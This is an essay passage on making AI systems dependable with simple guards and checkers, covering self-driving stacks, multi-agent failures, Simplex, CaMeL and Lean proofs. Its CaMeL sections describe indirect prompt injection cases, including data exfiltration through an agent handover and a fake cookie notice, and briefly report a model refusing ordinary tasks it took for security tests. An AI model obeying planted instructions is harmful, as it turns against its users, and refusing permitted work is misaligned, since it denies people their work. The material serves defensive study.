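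By late 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was combining end-to-end training with readable intermediate outputs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reported that a foundation model trained end to end controls Waymo's commercial fleet, as in Tesla's and Wayve's cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the model's parts exchange embeddings and learn together, but that the model also produces readable representations of objects, their attributes and elements of the road. Waymo uses these to check the driving while the car is moving, to run simulations and to grade the results. It divides the model's parts by speed. A sensor-fusion encoder handles immediate reactions, and a vision-language model, which Waymo (2026) calls too slow for real-time control, reasons about unusual scenes.

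An inspector can use a program to check that the planned path crosses none of the listed objects. But the inspector can't tell from the list why the car chose that path, because the embeddings also influenced the choice and can carry information that the list lacks, much as a concept score can leak. And if the model fails to list a child in the road, the check won't catch a path that hits the child.

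Nvidia has kept a classical driving stack alongside a newer reasoning stack. According to Nikkei Business's sponsored review of the *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit 2026*, each stack proposes a path and another layer chooses between them, which is one form of safety fallback. Nvidia's reasoning model, Alpamayo 2 Super, gives reasons for its decisions in words. It has 34 billion weights, and Nvidia compresses it to about 2 billion for use in a car, so anyone studying the large model is not studying the exact model that drives the car.

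In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argues that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. He has a commercial interest in saying so. Waymo's safety record is strong. Slides it presented in 2026 cover more than 170 million driverless miles and show at least 82% fewer crashes than an average human driver on each of three measures, including crashes that cause injuries. Like the evidence Hoare had for telephone exchanges in 1996, these figures come from years of running the system, and they don't show how much the readable outputs contributed.

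### Teams of language-model agents

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it use tools such as a web browser or a command line until it finishes a task. Many developers build teams of agents in which one plans, another writes code and another reviews it. This is another division into the steps of a flowchart, although it looks modular. An auditor can read all the messages between the agents because they are in plain English, but no contract states what each agent guarantees to the others.

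Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular frameworks for building such teams, and found failure rates from 41% to 86.7% on the tasks they examined. They sorted the failures in 1,642 records of agents at work into 14 kinds, in three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Agents repeat steps they have already finished |
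| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent withholds information or does not ask for it |
| Checking the result | 24% | A reviewer accepts a program after superficial checks |

In one case an agent that handled a phone app had the information that the login name must be a phone number. It did not pass this to the supervising agent, which did not request it, and the team tried the wrong name repeatedly before stopping. In Parnas's terms, the module hid information that belonged in its interface. In another case, a reviewing agent approved a chess program after checking that the code would compile, without testing whether it followed the rules of chess. Clearer roles and better checks raised success rates but did not make the teams reliable. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so the failure rates are out of date. The kinds of failure may last longer,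 since many involve information that one agent needs about another.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later measured how errors spread in a single handover from one agent to another. The receiving agent had its own evidence, such as retrieved documents or a description of a database, and answered each question with and without a message from the other agent. Receivers could answer 2,667 questions correctly alone, but the message made them get 297 of these (11.1%) wrong. The rate was 32% for the worst combination of receiver and task. In 77 of the 82 errors that the researchers examined closely, the receiver had adopted the sender's wrong answer.

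These receivers sometimes did worse after reading a bad message because they could not reliably ignore it, even when their instructions told them to put the evidence first. Labelling the message as unverified tool output made no detectable difference. Cutting off communication would not solve the problem, because removing messages from a sender that was right lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. An auditor who tested the receiver in isolation would have counted all 2,667 answers as correct.

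Whether a team of agents is worth its complexity depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, giving each the same computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents can study news, company filings and operations separately, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time and a single agent 35%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which succeeded 57% of the time, while the worst kind of team succeeded 17% of the time. To craft one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see, and a third to do the work.

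The study also reports that teams whose agents never communicate amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams whose agents communicate only through a coordinator. Those figures are estimates of extra work in the agents' transcripts, and wrong answers rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

There is also evidence that testing agents separately can work. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted errors into six kinds of team and measured two things for each agent: how incoming errors combined in its input, and how much of them it passed on. If one agent passes on 80% of an error and the next passes on 50% of what it receives, 40% should reach the end. With several types of error, each measurement becomes a table of numbers, and for a chain of two agents the prediction is

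ŷ = M₂A₂M₁A₁z,

where z is the inserted error, each A describes how an agent's input comes together, and each M describes how the agent responds to it. The predictions ranked the set-ups by how strongly errors affected the final output, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A statistical model that skipped the individual agents managed 0.47.

So agents can have something like a contract, but a weaker one than Rust's. The tables describe average changes in content and don't predict which answers will be wrong. Yu and colleagues also fitted each agent's table to its work in a particular team, so an auditor could not expect it to hold in a different team, whereas a programmer can expect a sorting routine to work in a different program.

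### An agent in a hundred lines

Some developers have instead removed nearly all the structure. The research group at Princeton and Stanford behind SWE-bench, a test that uses real bug reports, also publishes an agent called mini-SWE-agent. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. The program sends the conversation so far to a language model, takes a command from the reply, runs it, adds the output to the conversation and repeats. It has no special tools for searching or editing files and uses no other agents. By late 2025 it solved more than 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with the best model then available. The group's earlier agent had needed purpose-built commands, which better models made unnecessary.

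Kim, Gu and colleagues likewise found that a single agent did at least as well as any team on SWE-bench Verified. The single agent scored 52.2% and the best team 51.1%, but they used only 20 problems, and a difference that small means little.

Anyone who can program can read mini-SWE-agent in a few minutes and see that it has no obvious deficiencies and probably no hidden ones. They can also see that the model acts only through commands, that the program records every command in order, and that this record is also what the model saw. If something goes wrong, the fault is unlikely to be in complicated messaging between agents. But the code doesn't show which commands the model will issue. Almost all the behaviour comes from the model's weights, so the code meets Hoare's standard while the system as a whole doesn't. mini-SWE-agent gives people much less structure to check than a large team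 of agents would, but neither design makes the model any less opaque.

### The case for understood parts

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks developers should build AI from parts with a precise meaning in logic or probability theory, rather than start from an opaque model. People could then work out what a combination of parts will do. He calls this well-founded AI, and he contrasts making safe AI with training a system nobody understands and then trying to make it safe.

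One of Russell's own projects shows what he has in mind. NET-VISA analyses signals from a worldwide network of sensors that listen for nuclear tests. Its designers wrote down how often seismic events happen in each region, how long the waves take to travel, how likely each station is to detect them and how much noise it records. The program then looks for the set of events that best explains the signals, using Bayes' rule:

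P(events | signals) ∝ P(signals | events) × P(events).

A geophysicist can challenge any of these assumptions without reading the others, and can replace the estimate of travel times without changing the rest. This better-structured program also performed better. Nimar Arora, Russell and Erik Sudderth reported in 2013 that it missed about 60% fewer events than the system then in use. The approach is harder to extend to text or images. Geophysicists already knew how waves travel through the Earth, but nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a paragraph helpful or a photograph a picture of a chair.

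Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture proposed a compromise in 2023 called cognitive emulation. They accept language models as parts, but want to build systems that reason in steps a person could follow, with known limits on what each part can do. They call computation that nobody understands "magic" and want as little of it as possible. The proposal would give auditors much more to read, but a model used for one small step still has all its other abilities. The experiments with agents also suggest that auditors can't reliably predict from an English description of a step what the model will do when its input changes.

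Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, drew a harsher conclusion in a 2024 article for BCS, the British professional body for computing. He argued that a neural network has no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what it does, so engineers can't develop it piece by piece, check the pieces, or confidently reuse one elsewhere. They can only test the whole network, and those tests cover a tiny share of possible inputs. When a test fails, they can only retrain the network, with unpredictable effects on everything else it does. He thought professionals should avoid such systems in any serious application.

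Boiten's claim about structure is too strong if taken literally, because the circuit that closes quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse model is internal structure that clearly relates to what the model does. But his argument requires only a weaker claim. A circuit that people discover after training is not a module, because nothing limits how it interacts with the rest of the network. The bracket-counting channels in the same model connect to many other parts, and further training could change any of those connections.

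Defenders of neural networks can also reply that people rely on many things they can't take apart. Doctors, for example, prescribe drugs based on trials even when nobody fully knows how the drugs work. Waymo's mileage is similar evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with a rule against all serious use of neural networks. Unlike a contract, though, it applies only to the roads, weather and software version that produced it. A more basic reply is Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power eventually overtake structure that people build by hand. If he is right, insisting on understood parts means accepting weaker systems. NET-VISA is a counterexample in one field, while mini-SWE-agent, which improved as its developers removed structure, supports Sutton's argument.

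## Simple guards around learned components

The hundred lines of mini-SWE-agent are easy to read, but they run whatever command the model issues. A designer can instead use simple code to limit what an opaque component can do. The component still performs most of the task, but the guarantee that it stays within those limits depends on a guard, a simple trusted part that can block or replace its actions while the system runs.

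### Parnas and McCarthy on missile defence

David Parnas, who argued that each module should hide one design decision, was also an early critic of AI. In March 1983, President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads. Parnas joined a panel advising on the software and resigned in June 1985 because he thought nobody could ever have good reason to trust it. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight essays he sent with his resignation, one of which was about AI.

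Many AI programs of the time relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb. Researchers asked experts how they solved a problem, turned the answers into rules, and added another rule whenever the program got a case wrong. Parnas thought the experts' rules were "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate", and that adding rules this way usually produced an unpredictable program. He trusted such programs even less than badly structured ordinary ones.

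A month after the resignation, McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of AI research, wrote a letter answering "a number of scientists" who said nobody could make the missile software reliable. He did not name Parnas. He pointed out that AT&T's telephone switching program had 50 million lines, compared with an estimated 6 to 10 million instructions for missile defence, and had worked well from the moment AT&T turned it on. He wrote that programmers could prove parts of the missile software correct and test the rest in simulated battles harder than a real one.

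The telephone comparison answers the objection about size, but Parnas had others. Telephone engineers can repair their software over years of use, and as Hoare later noted, losing a little data is acceptable in an exchange. Nobody could test the missile software under realistic conditions or repair it during a short war. Proofs and simulations would also need a description of the enemy's warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of an attack. McCarthy's letter did not defend heuristic programs.

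Parnas returned to heuristics in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and included machine learning among them because it may fail in unusual situations. He recalled examining a 1967 thesis about a program that answered questions about drawings. He kept finding inputs that made the program fail, and the student's supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that the program "was not designed for antagonistic users".

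A year later, in *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2018) wrote that a program may use heuristics only if its results would be correct even when the heuristic choices are wrong. For example, CORELS, the program that searches for the best short rule list, could use a heuristic to choose which partial list to extend first. A bad choice would slow the search, but the final list would be just as good. Parnas also advised engineers to "use physics and math to guarantee correctness" and to use collected data to improve performance.

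### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had already developed a general way to build systems like this. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, remove or change items. A simple check then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, no matter what program or person does the fast sorting.

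Machines that move are harder to guard, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Simplex, Sha's design for controlling them, requires only a check that the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe its parts. The advanced controller is the complicated one and may contain neural networks. The baseline controller is simple, and engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in time. The states from which it can do so form the recoverable region. The switching logic decides which controller is in charge, and works like this:

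1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The switching logic works out every state the machine might be in at the next check if it carries out the command.
3. If all those states are in the recoverable region, the machine carries out the command.
4. If any of them is outside it, the baseline controller takes over.

The proof of safety has the same form as Hoare's rule for loops. The invariant is that the machine is in the recoverable region. Engineers make it true by starting the machine there. Step 3 keeps it true because the switching logic has checked every possible next state, and step 4 keeps it true because the baseline never takes the machine out of the region. The invariant therefore holds however long the machine runs. The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so it still holds if engineers retrain or replace that controller.

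The recoverable region has to be smaller than the set of safe states. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, compares switching at the very edge of safety to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. For some machines, engineers can compute the region as an ellipsoid,

{ x : xᵀPx ≤ 1 },

where x is a list of measurements, such as speed and angle, relative to the desired state. P is a table of numbers chosen so that xᵀPx keeps falling while the baseline is in control. Finding P takes some mathematics, but the running system only has to compute xᵀPx and compare it with 1.

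Engineers also have to show that faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the baseline or the switching logic, and that the baseline runs on time. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers on Simplex assume the baseline and switching logic are correct. Without proof that they are, the guarantee has no basis.

The proofs also usually overestimate where the machine might go. This makes the recoverable region too small, so the baseline takes over when it doesn't need to. Maderbacher and colleagues' system tries to correct this during use. After a takeover, it tries to prove that the baseline could have recovered from the state the takeover avoided. If the proof succeeds, the system adds that state to the region and won't intervene there again.

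### Reliability, complexity and effort

Engineers could instead build several complicated controllers and let them vote. Sha argued against this with a simple model, which *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on his slides, gives as

R = e^(−kCt/E).

R is the probability that a program works without failing for a time t, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent developing it, and k is a constant. Because budgets are finite, a team that builds three versions can spend only a third of the effort on each.

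Suppose one complex version has a 90% chance of completing a mission if it gets all the effort. With half the effort, its chance is 0.9², or 81%, and with a third it is 0.9³, or 72.9%. A backup one-tenth as complex would have a 97.9% chance with half the effort. If failures are independent and the system always notices when the first version fails, the options compare like this:

| How the team spends the same total effort | Chance that the system works |
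|---|---|
| One complex version | 90.0% |
| Three complex versions that vote | 81.9% |
| Two complex versions, one as a backup | 96.4% |
| One complex version and a simple backup | 99.6% |

In the last row, the system "works" if it keeps its critical functions, since the simple backup offers little else.

The formula is an assumption, chosen because it fits three observations: complexity causes bugs, the last bugs are the hardest to find, and budgets are limited. Sha acknowledged that independent failures and perfect detection are hard to achieve. The table therefore shows why a simple backup could be a better use of effort than a second complicated one, but its percentages do not predict how any real system will perform.

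Sha's main real example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is sophisticated and works well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses rules developed for the Boeing 747, which airlines had flown for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. The evidence for the secondary controller's reliability is its long use as well as its simplicity, so it is closer to Hoare's evidence about telephone exchanges than to the proof for seL4. Neither controller is a learned model, but the example shows that the arrangement is practical in a passenger aircraft.

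### Braking for a stationary obstacle

Suppose a learned model drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The baseline controller does nothing but brake. The brakes start to work 0.5 seconds after the order and then slow the car by 5 m/s². If v is the speed, τ the delay and a the deceleration, the car needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

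The car must therefore brake when the obstacle is 50 metres away. A guard that checks the distance every 0.1 seconds has to act slightly earlier, because the car travels 2 metres between checks. At 51 metres the guard must brake at once, because by the next check the distance would be 49 metres.

This guard is a few lines of arithmetic that anyone who knows some school physics can check. As long as its inputs are right and the brakes perform as expected, Hoare's argument applies well to the guard, and no command from the driving model can make the car hit the obstacle, even though the model may have billions of weights. On a wet road where the car can slow by only 4 m/s², it would need 60 metres to stop.

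Now suppose that the car measures the distance with a learned vision system, which places the obstacle 10 metres too far away. The guard brakes when the reported distance is 50 metres, but the true distance is 40. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes start to work and has 30 metres left to slow down. Its speed at the obstacle is

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = √100 = 10 metres per second,

or 36 km/h. The guard's code has no mistake in it, and the car still crashes. If the vision system misses the obstacle altogether, the car hits it at full speed.

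Engineers could restore the guarantee if they knew the vision system never overestimates a distance by more than 10 metres. The guard would then brake at a reported 60 metres. But someone would have to establish that limit for every obstacle, in every kind of light and weather, and no margin helps with an obstacle the system does not see. The guarantee now depends on trusting the vision system, which is the part of the design that people understand least. Replacing the vision system with evidence that a simple program can check would avoid this problem, where such evidence exists.

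### Guards with an unverified baseline

Many machines have no safety maneuver as easy to verify as braking in a straight line. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and the best programs for avoiding other aircraft may themselves be neural networks. A variant of Simplex therefore treats both controllers as black boxes and replaces the proof about the baseline controller with runtime checks.

Before each step, the baseline proposes a series of commands that should bring the machine to a state where it can remain safe. The guard simulates the advanced controller's next command followed by that series. If the simulated machine stays safe throughout, the real machine carries out the advanced controller's command and the guard stores the series. Otherwise, the machine follows the series stored at the previous step, which has already passed the check. A bad proposal from the baseline can therefore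 lead the guard to reject a safe command, but it does not make the machine unsafe.

This variant kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands. It removes the baseline from the trusted part but adds the simulation, which must describe the aircraft accurately and finish before the next command is due. It also needs to know where the other aircraft are, so it doesn't solve the problem of the misjudged distance.

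### Layers of guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the position that engineers cannot understand learned components well enough to vouch for them. Safety-critical systems often need a failure rate below one in a billion uses. Testing alone can't show that a system meets this standard, since even 95% confidence would take about three billion consecutive uses without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want designs that put as little trust as possible in the learned parts and surround them with simpler ones.

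They acknowledge that a guard for a car usually needs machine learning to detect other vehicles, so they propose guarding it with further layers. The innermost layer may use learned perception, but simpler or differently built systems monitor it, and the outermost layers are conventional software that engineers can verify. They also suggest restricting learned perception to narrowly defined conditions. In the braking example, a radar that times the echo from an obstacle could provide a second measurement of the distance, and the guard could use the shorter of the two.

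Layers help only to the extent that they fail at different times. Heavy rain may impair several sensors at once. Similarly, language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Using the shorter of two distance estimates also makes the car brake for obstacles that aren't there, which can be dangerous when another vehicle is close behind.

A guard that can override the main controller can itself cause an accident, so its inputs matter more as its authority grows. Bloomfield and Rushby list the Boeing 737's MCAS among failures in which parts interacted unexpectedly. This software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor was wrong and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts.

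Carmakers are starting to sell cars with a layered design. NVIDIA planned to launch its pair of driving stacks, one learned and one conventional, in the Mercedes-Benz CLA in the United States by the end of 2026. The CLA's software is only Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver is the last guard and must watch the road and be ready to take over. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a similar pairing for driverless taxis, and says that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has certified the development processes behind NVIDIA's safety system. That certification does not prove that the checks prevent collisions.

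### CaMeL and untrusted text

Language-model agents face a problem similar to the one posed by Simon's antagonistic users. An attacker can plant instructions in the emails or web pages an agent reads, such as an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, and the model sometimes follows them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Developers can train models to resist it, but nobody can show that a model will resist every wording an attacker might try.

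In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published CaMeL, a design that uses ordinary code to limit what untrusted text can cause. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request but not the untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but it cannot use tools and can only return values. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools.

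For example, a user might ask the agent to find Bob's address in a group chat and tell him about a meeting. The plan could be:

```
messages = read_chat("general")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker who posts "delete all files" in the chat cannot get any files deleted, because the plan has no step that deletes files and the model that wrote it never receives the chat as input. The attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. To guard against this, the interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short piece of code called a policy can check the labels and block the call. A policy might allow a password change only if the new password came from the user.

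CaMeL resembles Simplex in that its guarantee about the order of steps does not depend on the quarantined model resisting the attack. Its fallback is much simpler, since the interpreter just refuses to act. An auditor can also read the plan to see every step the agent might take before it takes any.

### What CaMeL costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which one agent gives work to several others. They used 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing emails, bank payments and travel bookings, and 949 attacked versions for each model. They set no policies, so the results measure only the protection that comes from fixing the plan in advance. They also tested multi-CaMeL, an extended version that controls what agents pass to each other.

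| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
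| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but every model completed fewer tasks with it. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, still completed more than three-quarters as many tasks as without it, while the other three completed about half as many. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it often refused tasks even when there was no attack, perhaps because they looked like a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

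Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can open a second file if the first shows that it's needed, but an agent with CaMeL can do so only if its plan included that possibility.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on these figures alone CaMeL only made it worse. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, have succeeded against every leading model tested in a large competition. GPT-5.5's result without CaMeL means that testers found no deficiency with these attacks. CaMeL adds an argument for why a whole class of attacks cannot work, and anyone can examine that argument's assumptions.

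*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed half as many tasks in a set of banking tasks when its policy checks were turned on. The alternative is often to ask a person to approve each risky action, but labels can reduce the number of approvals needed. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that tracked labels and asked for approval only when a policy check failed needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human interventions than an ordinary agent, and completed as many tasks.

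### Attacks outside the guarantee

A guarantee that holds for each agent does not necessarily hold for a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent kept the database's contents away from its own planning model but included them in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

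Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the main test exploited the interface between agents, which had a single channel for trusted instructions and untrusted data, so the data arrived as instructions. Multi-CaMeL provides a separate channel for each, and its interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions. No attack succeeded against Multi-CaMeL, but the table shows that this protection further reduced the number of tasks every model completed.

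The interpreter can also lose track of a secret. Garby and colleagues give an example based on a problem that computer scientists have known about since the 1970s. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
a = True
b = True
if balance > 10000:  a = False
if a:                b = False
if b:                send_email("The balance is high")
```

If the balance is 12,000, the third line changes a, and CaMeL labels a as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so b keeps its original value and its public label. The last line sends the email because b appears unrelated to the balance. If the balance is 8,000, b becomes false and the last line doesn't send the email. Anyone who receives the email therefore learns something about the balance, even if a policy forbids it.

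An attacker cannot insert these lines into a plan, so the flaw matters only if the privileged model happens to write something similar. Still, Hoare worried about this kind of fault, a small gap in a trusted part that looks complete. Garby and colleagues responded by building their own interpreter, with a machine-checked proof that secret or untrusted values cannot influence results labelled as free of them, except through whether the program finishes or through steps that explicitly change a label. On the banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL without its policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

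Policies are also limited because each one checks a single tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles security alerts and must close or escalate every ticket it opens. An agent that leaves a ticket open breaks this rule without making any call that a policy could block. Their extension turns the plan into a diagram of all its possible paths and checks the rule on every path before the plan runs. It caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison favours the extension, because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to express. Still, refusing to act is not always safe. One of the seven plans failed to disconnect a computer that an attacker had taken over.

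CaMeL also does not guarantee a good plan. In another test by Nikolaou and colleagues, with no attacks, 22 of 97 plans passed both systems' security checks but failed to do what the user wanted. A policy could have caught all of these only if someone had first stated precisely what the user wanted.

Attacks on what the agent perceives are the hardest to rule out. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so its plan has to cover everything that might appear there. The plans averaged 213 lines with 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for agents that use ordinary tools, so they are harder to read. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models.

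An attacker could not add steps to these plans but could influence which branch the agent took. Many plans include a step for closing cookie notices on websites. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model detected a cookie notice there, the interpreter clicked on it as planned, and the agent arrived at the attacker's website. A policy is little help here, because the same click may close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. As with the car that misjudged its distance from the obstacle, the guard worked correctly on incorrect output from a learned model. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation, but they expect any defence against such attacks to be probabilistic.

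## Simple checkers for complicated AI output

The guard in the braking example failed because it could not check the distance reported by the vision system. Some results, though, are much easier to check than to find. Someone who tries to factor 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83. But anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. That check works equally well whether the factors came from a careful mathematician, a lucky guess or a neural network that nobody understands.

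A checker is a simple, trusted program that accepts or rejects a finished result. It relies on a certificate, which is evidence supplied with the result that lets the checker confirm it without repeating the work. Only the checker then has to meet Hoare's standard, so the result and whatever produced it can be arbitrarily complicated.

A certificate supports only one claim. The multiplication does not show that 83 and 97 are prime, since 8,052 = 66 × 122 passes the same check. To show that they are prime, it is enough to check that neither is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, because any composite number below 121 has a prime factor below 11.

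### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

Computer scientists call an algorithm certifying if, with every answer, it produces a certificate that can be used to check the answer. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two groups with no rivals in the same group. If a program answers that this is possible, its certificate is the split, which the teacher can check against the list of rivals. If it answers that this is impossible, its certificate can be an odd number of pupils arranged in a ring, each a rival of the next. The pupils would have to alternate between the groups around the ring, which would put the last in the same group as the first, who is a rival. One of the two certificates always exists, so if the program produces neither, the teacher knows it has a bug.

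Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher learned the value of certificates from their own mistake. One program in LEDA, their library of algorithms, decides whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. In 1993 a user sent them such a drawing of a network for which the program had answered no. Their later version backs up every "no" with a part of the network that can't be drawn without crossings.

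In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University applied the idea to whole programs and called it proof-carrying code. An operating system might need to run a stranger's code, such as a filter that picks out certain network packets, inside its kernel. The system's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that the filter may read the packet but no other memory. The stranger sends the filter with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer derives a formula from the filter's instructions which, if true, guarantees that the filter is safe, and then checks that the proof proves that formula.

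An attacker who changes the code also changes the formula, so the old proof will usually no longer fit. If it does fit, the changed code is safe too. Checking a filter took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran at full speed with no further checks. Necula and Lee had moved the hard work of proving the code safe to the person who wanted it to run. A filter can obey the policy and still pick out the wrong packets, because the proof covers only memory use.

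### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted one of the most famous results in their subject on this kind of evidence alone. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, there is the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

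On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Instead of a paper, Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading them at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days.

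A Lean proof is a certificate. Its author can find the argument by any method but has to deliver it as a chain of small steps. A program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows the fixed rules of Lean's logic. Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

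Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four within about a day:

1. Is the statement right? Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
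2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that did not depend on Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly the same.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did two checkers called con-leche and con-ron and several others that outsiders had written in different programming languages. They worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

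Individual mathematicians ran their own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports replaying all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel. He also ran nanoda, an independently written checker, on the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. Neither checker found an error.

Lean's kernel is much shorter than Alpöge's proof, but it doesn't meet Hoare's standard of simplicity, because nobody can see at a glance that a program of its size has no deficiencies. In an online discussion between Dvořák and van Doorn (2025), *Trusted codebase size*, van Doorn guessed that the kernel had about 20,000 lines, and put the independent checkers at 6,000 to 8,000. On his figures, the proof is about 850 times as long as the official kernel, which is more than twice as long as seL4.

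### Bugs in the checkers

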